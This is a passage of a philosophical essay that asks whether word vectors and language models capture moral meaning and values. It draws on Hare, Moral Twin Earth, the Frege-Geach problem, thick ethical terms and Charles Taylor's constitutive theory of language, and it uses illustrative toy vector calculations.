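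They claim only that a lack of contact with the world isn't a good reason to deny that the model's words refer, not that they have proved the words do. In their view, whether the words refer depends on whether the model counts as part of the community. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns against making membership too easy, because the argument draws on the work of the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who thought that speakers need certain intentions, such as intending to refer to the same kind of stuff as other speakers. It also notes that a model's words can refer even if the model doesn't intend to assert anything or persuade anyone.

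The pattern claim hardly depends on whether the model's own words refer. The counts come from the words of people who were referring to theft when they wrote about it, so they can be evidence of what those people thought about it. The stance claim requires more than reference, because a burglar who boasts about his thefts and the judge who condemns him both refer to theft but evaluate it differently.

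Words such as "good" raise a further difficulty, because people don't agree on who the experts are. In *Good on Twin Earth* (1997), Geoffrey Sayre-McCord points out that we defer to scientists about the true nature of water but not of goodness. We change our view of what is good when our moral theory changes. Mandelkern and Linzen also accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, so what its words refer to could be indeterminate. That probably matters little for "elm", but it matters a great deal for "just" if the communities apply the word to different things.

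### Hare's missionary

The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought that the meaning of "good" lies mainly in its use to commend things. *The Language of Morals* (1952) distinguishes this prescriptive meaning from a word's descriptive meaning, which conveys what the thing is like. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals and learns their word for "good". The missionary applies it to people who are meek and gentle, while the islanders apply it to bold people who collect many scalps. The missionary has still translated the word correctly, because both sides use it to commend. If the word simply meant "gentle" to the missionary and "bold" to the islanders, they would be talking about different things, but they actually disagree about whom to admire.

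Now suppose the missionary has no contact with the islanders, only a large collection of their writing. Word vectors would combine the two kinds of meaning, because a word's neighbours include both words for the things people apply it to and words that accompany commending. Four contexts illustrate this, with invented scores and the islanders' words already translated.

| Word | "gentle" | "bold" | "admire" | "imitate" |
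|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missionary's "good" | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Islanders' "good" | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Islanders' "fierce" | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The cosine between the two words for "good" is 0 across all the contexts, 1 if we use only "admire" and "imitate", and −1 if we use only "gentle" and "bold". The vectors reflect both that the two sides use their words to commend and that they commend different things, so the result depends on which contexts the researcher includes.

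The last row shows another problem. The islanders admire fierce people, so in these four contexts their words for "good" and "fierce" are indistinguishable. More text would help, because people also call spears, meals and canoes good but don't usually call them fierce. "Good" is the more general word of praise, so its wider range of neighbours could distinguish it from "fierce".

Programs can match words across languages without a dictionary. Piantadosi and Hill cite work that aligned the vectors of two languages well enough to translate between them. Bender and Koller admit that very accurate translation of this kind would seem to contradict their thesis, unless translation doesn't require understanding. Hare's case gives some support to the idea that it doesn't. The missionary commends people when he uses the islanders' word, but a program could pair that word with "good" from the pattern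 of its neighbours without commending anyone.

The example also matters for how researchers choose anchors. Words such as "honest" and "gentle" define a scale by what we think is good, while "admire" and "despise" define it by the attitude of approval or disapproval. If a community had very different values from ours, a scale based on "honest" and "gentle" would rank its heroes as villains. A scale based on "admire" and "despise" would be closer to the community's own ranking.

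### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a disagreement like the one between Hare's missionary and the islanders, but between people on different planets. They used it to attack a theory on which moral words refer much as "water" does. On this theory, "right" refers to whatever natural property causally regulates people's use of the word. If people's use of "right" ultimately responds to how acts affect happiness, then rightness consists in how acts affect happiness.

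The attack builds on Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. On Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Most philosophers agree that the inhabitants' word "water" refers to XYZ and so differs in meaning from ours. Moral Twin Earth is like Earth, and its inhabitants use "right" and "wrong" to evaluate people and actions just as we do, but a different property regulates their use of the words. Suppose our use is regulated by an act's effect on happiness, and theirs by whether the act keeps to certain duties. The causal theory then implies that "right" means different things on the two planets, as "water" does on Earth and Twin Earth. Horgan and Timmons think it much more natural to say that people on both planets mean the same thing by "right" and disagree about what is right.

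Vectors from the two planets' texts would show that "right" occurs near "ought", "blame" and "guilt" on both, but nearer to "happiness" on one and to "promise" on the other. This pattern could reflect a difference in meaning or a moral disagreement. Likewise, if two real communities' vectors for "fair" differ, the communities may disagree about fairness or have different concepts that share a translation.

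Moral Twin Earth also weakens the attempt to extend Mandelkern and Linzen's argument to moral words. If Horgan and Timmons are right, the kind of causal history that connects "water" to water isn't enough to give "right" its meaning. A model trained on texts from both planets would inherit one role for "right" and two conflicting causal histories.

Some philosophers reject the thought experiment. Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, argues that our reactions to it have no value as evidence, because they concern a language we don't speak. Competent English speakers don't need to know what would fix a word's reference in every imaginable community. Merli (2002), in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, suggests that we hear a real disagreement partly because we think both moral theories contain some truth. If Dowell is right, we find out what moral words mean by studying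 how competent speakers use them. Word vectors could then provide some of the evidence, but not the evidence about gestures, actions and feelings.

### Clauses that nobody asserts

Hare's account of "good" has a well-known problem, which Peter Geach raised in 1960, drawing on an idea of the logician Gottlob Frege. It applies to any theory on which calling something wrong mainly expresses an attitude. The philosopher A. J. Ayer held such a theory. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege–Geach problem* explains, he thought "wrong" works more like "dammit" than like "common". Consider this argument:

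Lying is wrong. If lying is wrong, then getting your brother to lie is wrong. So getting your brother to lie is wrong.

Someone who accepts the conditional need not disapprove of lying, because the "if" clause doesn't assert that lying is wrong. Yet the argument works only if "wrong" means the same in the conditional as in the premise that lying is wrong. So the meaning of "wrong" can't just be the disapproval speakers express when they call something wrong. The handbook chapter *The Frege Geach Problem* makes the same point about denial. Defenders of such theories have proposed replies, and philosophers still dispute whether any succeeds.

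This is a problem for anyone who argues that text carries a stance because approval and disapproval are part of what moral words mean. A more practical version of the problem affects word counts, because every sentence in this table adds one to the count for "lying" near "wrong".

| Sentence | Does the writer condemn lying? |
|---|---|
| Lying is wrong. | Yes |
| If lying is wrong, many diplomats are in trouble. | The sentence leaves it open |
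| My aunt thinks lying is wrong. | The sentence leaves it open |
| "Lying is wrong," said the swindler, pocketing the money. | The sentence leaves it open |
| Yes, Grandma, lying is wrong, and so are elbows on the table. | Probably not, since the writer is mocking the rule |

Conditional, quoted and ironic sentences distort the ratio of praise to condemnation mainly when they are concentrated on particular subjects. If they make up 30 per cent of the praise and 30 per cent of the condemnation of every act, the ratio is the same as it would be without them.

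Reformers are a good example. Suppose that newspapers of the 1850s praised a campaigner against slavery 20 times and condemned her 80 times. Her score, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of praise to condemnation, is −2. This accurately reflects the newspapers' opinion, but not that of her supporters, who seldom got into print. A century later, historians who all admire her write 200 sentences about her, praising her in 120 and quoting the old insults in the other 80 to show what she endured. Her score rises only to 0.58, because the quoted insults count as condemnation.

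Language models can take such context into account, but don't always. Bender and Koller cite a study by Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao in which BERT did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers added negated versions. Newer models answer questions about conditionals and irony much better. But a model can answer such questions correctly even if all five sentences in the table have similar projections on a moral direction. Researchers could check this by comparing the projections for many sets of sentences like these.

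### Words that describe and evaluate at once

The evaluative words discussed so far, such as "good" and "wrong", describe little of what a thing is like. Philosophers call them thin terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016) contrasts them with thick terms, such as "cruel", "courageous" and "tactful", which both evaluate and describe. A cruel act is bad in a particular way, because somebody causes suffering and is indifferent to it or enjoys it.

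Some of the best evidence for the pattern claim comes from thick terms. A writer who calls a man "stingy" and one who calls him "thrifty" may be describing the same habits but disagree about whether they are good. Since the subject is the same, the choice of word reveals the evaluation, even if neither writer uses "good" or "bad". If one community's newspapers call careful spenders thrifty and another's call them stingy, the vectors for those spenders should differ accordingly.

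However, philosophers disagree about how the two parts of a thick term fit together. Some think that "cruel" combines a neutral description with a separate judgment that acts of this kind are bad. Others deny that anyone could pick out exactly the cruel acts without sharing, or at least understanding, the evaluation. A good-bad direction seems to support the first view, because it lets us split the vector w for "cruel" into two parts:

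w = (w·g)g + [w − (w·g)g]

Here g is the good-bad direction with length 1. The equation holds for any vector and any direction, including one chosen at random. The first part, which lies along g, looks like the concept's evaluation, and the second looks like its description. But the equation would still hold if evaluation and description were inseparable, so we can't use it to determine whether they are.

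According to the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts*, many writers think that a thick term's evaluation can also change from negative to positive with context. Calling a comedian's impressions of politicians cruel, for example, may be a compliment. A fixed word vector averages these uses, as it did with "unpredictable". Thick terms can also occur in clauses that nobody asserts, as in "if he was cruel, she should leave him", which doesn't accuse him of cruelty.

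### What people call good

Even if researchers solved all these problems and had a perfect record of what every writer had called good, they still wouldn't know what is good. For example, the campaigner against slavery scored −2 in the newspapers, which were wrong about her.

More text can't close the gap between what writers call good and what is good. Each new sentence adds a premise of the form "this writer called that thing good", and no number of such premises implies that the thing is good. To reach that conclusion, we need a further premise, such as that whatever most people call good is good. We could probably find this premise in the text too, but that would show only that somebody had written it, and we would still need a reason to think the writer was right.

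What people call true can likewise differ from what is true. For centuries many writers called whales fish, and counting their sentences would not have corrected the mistake. But people could examine whales, and they now agree on how to classify them. Moral questions have no equally accepted procedure, which is why Sayre-McCord says we settle them within moral theory rather than by deferring to science.

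One could replace majority opinion with a less crude premise, that a thing is good if people would approve of it after considering all the arguments and facts. Text would then be useful evidence because it contains many of the arguments, but the premise is about what people would think under those better conditions rather than what they have written. Alternatively, one could accept the causal theory that Horgan and Timmons attack, on which goodness itself regulates how people use "good". Their use of the word would then be evidence of goodness, as a thermometer's reading is evidence of temperature. A researcher who takes this view has to show that goodness, rather than custom, self-interest or the opinions of newspaper owners, regulates how people use the word.

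G. E. Moore's "open question" argument, from the early twentieth century, helps explain the difficulty. Moore argued that, whatever natural property we choose, it always makes sense to ask whether things that have it are good. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* (2014) treats Horgan and Timmons's thought experiment as a revival of this argument. A high score on a good-bad direction is also a natural property. If a direction fitted to all the text in the world gave eating meat a score of 0.8, a vegetarian could accept the measurement and still ask whether people ought to eat meat.

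## Charles Taylor's view that language helps to constitute values

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thinks that, for many values, the words in which people describe what matters to them help to make those values what they are. Most of the arguments so far assume that values are separate from the words people use about them, and concern how well the words record the values. If Taylor is right, a map of how a community uses "noble" and "base" is evidence of its values and also describes part of them.

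### Two kinds of theory

Taylor drew the contrast in two essays in his *Philosophical Papers* (1985), *Language and human nature* and *Theories of meaning*, the second of which he had given as a British Academy lecture in 1980. A designative theory explains a word's meaning by what it stands for. In a later essay, *The Importance of Herder*, Taylor calls this an ancient view that Hobbes and Locke revived in the seventeenth century. On a designative theory, a woman's contempt for cheats exists whether or not she has a word for it, and "contempt" is its label.

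An expressive theory starts from cases such as a smile. We can point to a book without using the word "book", but we can't show someone the joy in a smile apart from the face. Taylor thinks that much of language works like the smile. He imagines two strangers travelling together through a hot country. One says to the other, "Whew, it's hot". Each had already noticed the heat privately, and the remark makes it something they are putting up with together, even though it gives no information, since both are sweating.

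In *The Language Animal* (2016), Taylor called the two kinds of theory enframing and constitutive. An enframing theory describes human life, purposes and thought without mentioning language, then explains language as something that serves them. A constitutive theory holds that language makes new purposes, meanings and kinds of behaviour possible, so we can't describe human life first and add language afterwards. Taylor takes the constitutive view mainly from the eighteenth-century German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder.

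Herder was responding to a story by the French philosopher Condillac about two children alone in a desert. At first they cry out in fear when they are in danger, as animals do. Then they realise they can make the cry on purpose, to warn each other or to think about danger when none is present. Herder complained that Condillac had presupposed the whole of language from the start. The story explains how the children gain control over a link between a sound and a danger, but not how they come to grasp the sound as a word for danger.

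Taylor argues that describing something requires sensitivity to whether a word is right. Someone who calls a figure a triangle accepts that the word could be wrong, depending on the figure's features. A parrot that squawks "triangle" at every triangle has no such sense, so Taylor denies that it describes anything. He also imagines rats trained to reach cheese by going through a door marked with a triangle. Their response is right only because it gets them to the cheese. Taylor calls this task rightness, and distinguishes it from the intrinsic rightness of a word that fits the thing it describes.

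The Information Philosopher, a website hostile to Taylor, asks whether he means morality by "rightness". Taylor means the fit between a word and a thing, which applies to triangles as much as to crimes. But the question of fit also arises for moral words. A soldier who wonders whether he was brave or reckless is looking for the right word, and a great deal depends on which one he chooses.

### Strong evaluation

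In *What is human agency?*, another of the 1985 papers, Taylor asked what we attribute to human agents but not to animals. He answered that people evaluate their own desires. Sometimes they only compare how much they want things, as when they choose between a holiday by the sea and one in the mountains. Taylor called someone who never does more than this a "simple weigher", as the chapter *Strong Evaluations* explains.

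A strong evaluator also ranks desires as worthy or base. She may want revenge very much and still reject it because she thinks spite is beneath her. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, calls strong evaluation Taylor's central concept and traces it from 1976 to *The Language Animal*. Taylor also ties it to identity. *Charles Taylor* (In Due Course) quotes his view that no list of facts about a person's body, origins or abilities can define who that person is, because identity depends on fundamental evaluations.

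One of Taylor's examples is a man who eats too much. At first he thinks of his craving for cake as degrading, and wants to be someone whose appetites don't rule him. Then somebody persuades him to see the problem as one of quantity, in which too much cake is bad because it will ruin his health and deprive him of other pleasures. His weight and the cake are the same as before, and he still has reason to stop overeating. But Taylor argues that the man experiences the struggle differently, because he no longer feels that his dignity is at stake.

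Taylor calls such descriptions articulations. They are attempts to put into words something that is unclear at first, and they partly shape what they describe. Calling a craving degrading can change what it is like to have it, unlike calling a table brown, which leaves the table as it was. *Self-interpreting animals* defends the general claim that people's understanding of themselves is part of what they are.

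In a 1985 review for the London Review of Books, Jonathan Lear explained how Taylor's argument applies to shame. A person can feel shame only in a world that contains shameful situations, since otherwise nothing would make the feeling one of shame. Equally, no situation would be shameful in a world where nobody could feel shame. Yet being shameful is different from causing shame, because people can be ashamed of something that isn't shameful, such as a regional accent, or fail to be ashamed of a betrayal. Taylor concluded that we can't divide shame into a neutral fact and a private reaction to it.

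### What each theory makes of the vectors

On a designative theory, word vectors are indirect evidence of attitudes. A writer who chooses "stingy" over "thrifty" already disapproves, and the choice reveals it. The main question is then how accurate the evidence is. If vectors from a country's newspapers indicate a different attitude to divorce than a survey of its population does, at least one of the two is a poor measure of the population's attitude.

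On an expressive theory, people work out and express what they think of divorce in both the survey answers and the newspaper articles, so the two can differ without either being a faulty measurement. Taylor also argues that strong evaluations depend on contrasts, so that nobody could understand "noble" without some idea of what is base. A direction built from pairs such as "noble" and "base" would then correspond to contrasts that people use to sort their desires and that are part of the values themselves.

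Taylor applies this idea to societies as well as individuals. Michael Forster, who reviewed *The Language Animal* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, cites Taylor's example of the word "equality" entering the political life of ancient Greece. On Taylor's theory, citizens who began to demand equality entered a new relation to one another, which they could not have had without some such notion. A designative theory would instead hold that the relation already existed and the Greeks found a name for it. On his view, vectors trained on Greek texts from before and after the change would represent part of the change itself.

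The theory also makes a prediction that could be tested with word vectors. According to Forster, Taylor thinks that languages differ most in moral and social meanings, and much less in everyday descriptions of nature. Words such as "honour" should therefore align less well between languages than words such as "branch". The studies by Lewis and colleagues and by Thompson and colleagues don't settle whether this is true. Their results for abstract words conflict, "branch" aligned badly, and neither study analysed terms of strong evaluation separately.

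A single good-bad scale fits Taylor's theory poorly because it compares everything by amount, as the simple weigher does. Suppose one coordinate measures health and another measures dignity, with "fattening" at (−2, 0) and "degrading" at (0, −2). Both words score about −1.4 on a general good-bad direction of (0.71, 0.71). The overeater's two ways of seeing his craving would then receive the same score, although Taylor's example is about the difference between them. Separate directions for health and dignity would distinguish them.

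*Charles Taylor on Constitutive Theory of Language and Self-Interpreting Animals* attributes a more sweeping view to him, that we can articulate the evaluations in our emotions but can't quantify them. This need not rule out word vectors, because they quantify how people use words, not the emotions themselves. A high score for "degrading" on some scale doesn't measure how degraded the man feels. But a supporter of Taylor should then treat the numbers as a guide to which contrasts a community draws, and read the texts to understand those contrasts.

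### The person looking for the word

Articulation is something a person does. The overeater is trying to understand his own craving, and he can get it wrong or do better later. Vectors lose much of this effort to understand even when they record all his words. Suppose a woman kept quiet while her employer cheated a customer. In March she writes in her diary, "My silence was prudence," and in June, "My silence was cowardice." Another woman writes the same two sentences in the opposite order. The first has come to blame herself and the second to excuse herself, though both used the same words.

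A co-occurrence table can't tell them apart. If the window stays within a sentence, the count for any word w and context c is a sum over the n sentences:

#(w,c) = #₁(w,c) + #₂(w,c) + … + #ₙ(w,c)

The sum is the same in any order, so both diaries produce the same table. The table doesn't record the change of mind, which is where Taylor thinks the value takes shape. If a researcher adds hundreds of other diaries, "silence" will end up somewhere between "prudence" and "cowardice", which may not match what any of the writers ever thought.

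Philosophy Now's *The Language Animal by Charles Taylor* remarks that people, unlike molluscs and aardvarks, can answer the scientist back by contesting the identities ascribed to them, and can change by revising how they understand themselves. If a researcher told the first woman that her community associates silence with prudence, she could reply that this is what is wrong with her community. Her reply would be a new articulation that the existing vectors would not reflect.

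These objections are weaker against the idea that a vector describes the vocabulary in which people form their values than against the idea that it contains anyone's values. Neither diarist invented "cowardice", and both had to choose from words that other people had taught them. An average over many writers may describe that shared stock of contrasts reasonably well, as a dictionary can describe a language without recording any conversation. Taylor's theory supports, at most, treating word vectors as a partial description of a community's values, and an incomplete one even of its means of expression. According to Forster, Taylor thinks that gestures, ritual and art also help to constitute moral meanings, and most of these never appear in a body of text.

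Lear's criticism of Taylor leaves more room for such descriptions. Taylor argued that the methods of natural science can't account for properties like being shameful. Lear compared shame with the colour green. Nobody could explain green without mentioning how things look to observers, but this doesn't prevent a scientific account of colour. He suggested that people who live among shameful situations could similarly gain "a perspective on shame which is not the perspective of shame itself", although he admitted it was unclear what this would be like. Word vectors could contribute to such a perspective. The researchers who choose the anchor words have to know what shame is, which fits Lear's suggestion that only beings sensitive to shameful situations could have this perspective.

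### Whether activations do better

Activations keep some of the information that the co-occurrence table loses. A language model processes "prudence" before "cowardice" in the first diary and after it in the second, so its activations at the end of the two diaries can differ. A researcher could train a probe on many such diaries and test whether it distinguishes the writer's current view from one she has given up. If the probe succeeded with careful controls for which word came last, this would show that the model tracks who holds an evaluation and when, which would answer part of the complaint about missing speakers.

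It would not show that the model had articulated anything for itself. Taylor distinguishes between designative and constitutive theories of language, and a constitutive theory applies to every competent speaker. Whether it applies to a language model depends on whether the model uses words with a sense of their rightness. *Designative vs Constitutive Language*, an entry in the online glossary You On AI Field Guide, is therefore too quick to say that Taylor's distinction separates what large language models do from human articulation.

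Taylor's rats suggest an argument that it doesn't. In its main training, a model succeeds when it predicts the word a writer used. If the writer called a cruel joke "harmless", then "harmless" is the correct prediction. Success means matching the text, just as success for the rats means getting the cheese. Writers usually try to choose fitting words, so the matching word will often be the fitting one too, but training rewards only the match.

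The argument shows only that the training task doesn't require a sense of intrinsic rightness, and training might still produce one. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for surviving and reproducing, which is also task rightness, yet we care about finding the right word. To find out whether a model has this sense, we have to look at what it does once trained.

One sign would be that its later choices change in response to good redescriptions but not bad ones. Suppose a model, acting as an office assistant, refuses to forward a colleague's private message. Researchers could tell one copy that it had been respecting a confidence and another that it had been avoiding long messages, then give both copies new requests. If each description changed the later choices equally, the model would probably be following whatever text it was given. Arif and colleagues' experiment with false customs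 gives some reason to expect this. If only the fitting description had an effect, the result would look more like Taylor's overeater, though it still wouldn't show that anything mattered to the model.

Taylor would probably want more than that. In Forster's summary, he argues that feelings are part of how we understand many moral terms. On this view, someone who had never felt anything like shame would lack part of the meaning of "shameful", however well they predicted when others would use it. The constitutive theory therefore supports treating text as part of human values, but it makes the stance claim harder to defend for a model that has no feelings.

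### Animals and infants

Taylor does not deny that a baby reaching for her mother, or a dog guarding its food, seems to value something without words. In *The Language Animal* he accepts that an animal is aware of food or a predator in the sense that these shape what it does, but he denies that it can judge its desires as worthy or base. In *Theories of meaning* he compared anger with indignation. An animal can be angry, but to be indignant one has to think that somebody has violated a standard.

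Taylor's further reply about infants, according to Forster, follows the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who thinks that children share intentions with others before they develop a separate point of view. Taylor also thinks that bodily expression helps make language possible. A child who has not learned the word "unfair" can therefore already take part in the exchanges that will give the word its meaning.

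Critics doubt that the line between people and animals is as sharp as Taylor's view requires. Forster cites Darwin and Irene Pepperberg's research on parrots as evidence that even parrots do more than mimic, and adds that Herder himself later argued for continuity between humans and animals. A review from LSE (2016) discusses Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned to sign. If she signed "sorry", she might have understood the word, or she might only have produced the behaviour people expected. Taylor's test would be whether she could recognise "sorry" as the wrong sign when she had done no harm.

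The book's reviewer in Times Higher Education objected that Taylor does not explain how language and meaning began, which is close to what Herder said about Condillac. Taylor does suggest, following the psychologist Merlin Donald, that human culture began with imitation and passed through myth and ritual before reaching theory. Forster notes that Taylor adopts this idea only tentatively because the evidence is unclear.

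For the study of word vectors, Taylor's concession that babies and dogs can like and dislike things without language matters more than exactly where the line falls. If he is right, language doesn't constitute that kind of valuing, which is the kind the vectors recover best. A toothache, for example, is unpleasant with or without the word. The constitutive theory is therefore least relevant to the best-supported finding. It applies more naturally to terms such as "honour" and "degrading", where the evidence from vectors is much thinner.

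### New descriptions of old values

Describing something differently often doesn't change it. A company that starts calling its dismissals "rightsizing" doesn't make them kinder, and the people who lost their jobs will be just as bitter. Taylor agrees that thinking something doesn't make it true. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), he wrote that we can't force just any new description on ourselves, and that we can be wrong about those we gladly accept. The overeater's new way of seeing his craving changes his experience because he comes to believe it, but he might still be deceiving himself.

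A designative theorist will respond that if a description can be mistaken, there seems to be something for it to be mistaken about, namely the man's real attitude, which existed before he described it. Taylor's answer is that the man began with an unclear sense of what mattered, which was definite enough to make some descriptions wrong but not to settle on one, and that describing it makes it more definite. This is plausible for a man who can't tell whether he is ashamed or merely worried about his health, but less so for someone who knows that he hates his neighbour and only needs a polite word for it.

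A designative theorist can also accept everything Taylor says about the overeater and deny that it shows constitution. The new description may have caused a new feeling, as bad news causes grief. Taylor's best reply is the comparison of anger with indignation. The thought that somebody has done wrong is part of indignation and not only its cause, because without that thought the feeling would only be anger. This reply works for feelings that include a judgment, but it doesn't show that the judgment has to be in words. A designative theorist may say that a person can think "that was wrong" without language.

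Forster finds the word "constitutive" ambiguous here. It could mean that language helps make up our thoughts and meanings, or that it also helps make up the things we think about. He considers it plausible that language is involved in what moral badness and democracy are, but not in what the solar system is. He also points out that two views Taylor attacks together are independent. Someone could believe that thought is impossible without language and still hold that the basic function of language is to describe. If both were true, a community might be unable to have its values without its moral vocabulary, and its texts could still describe those values badly.
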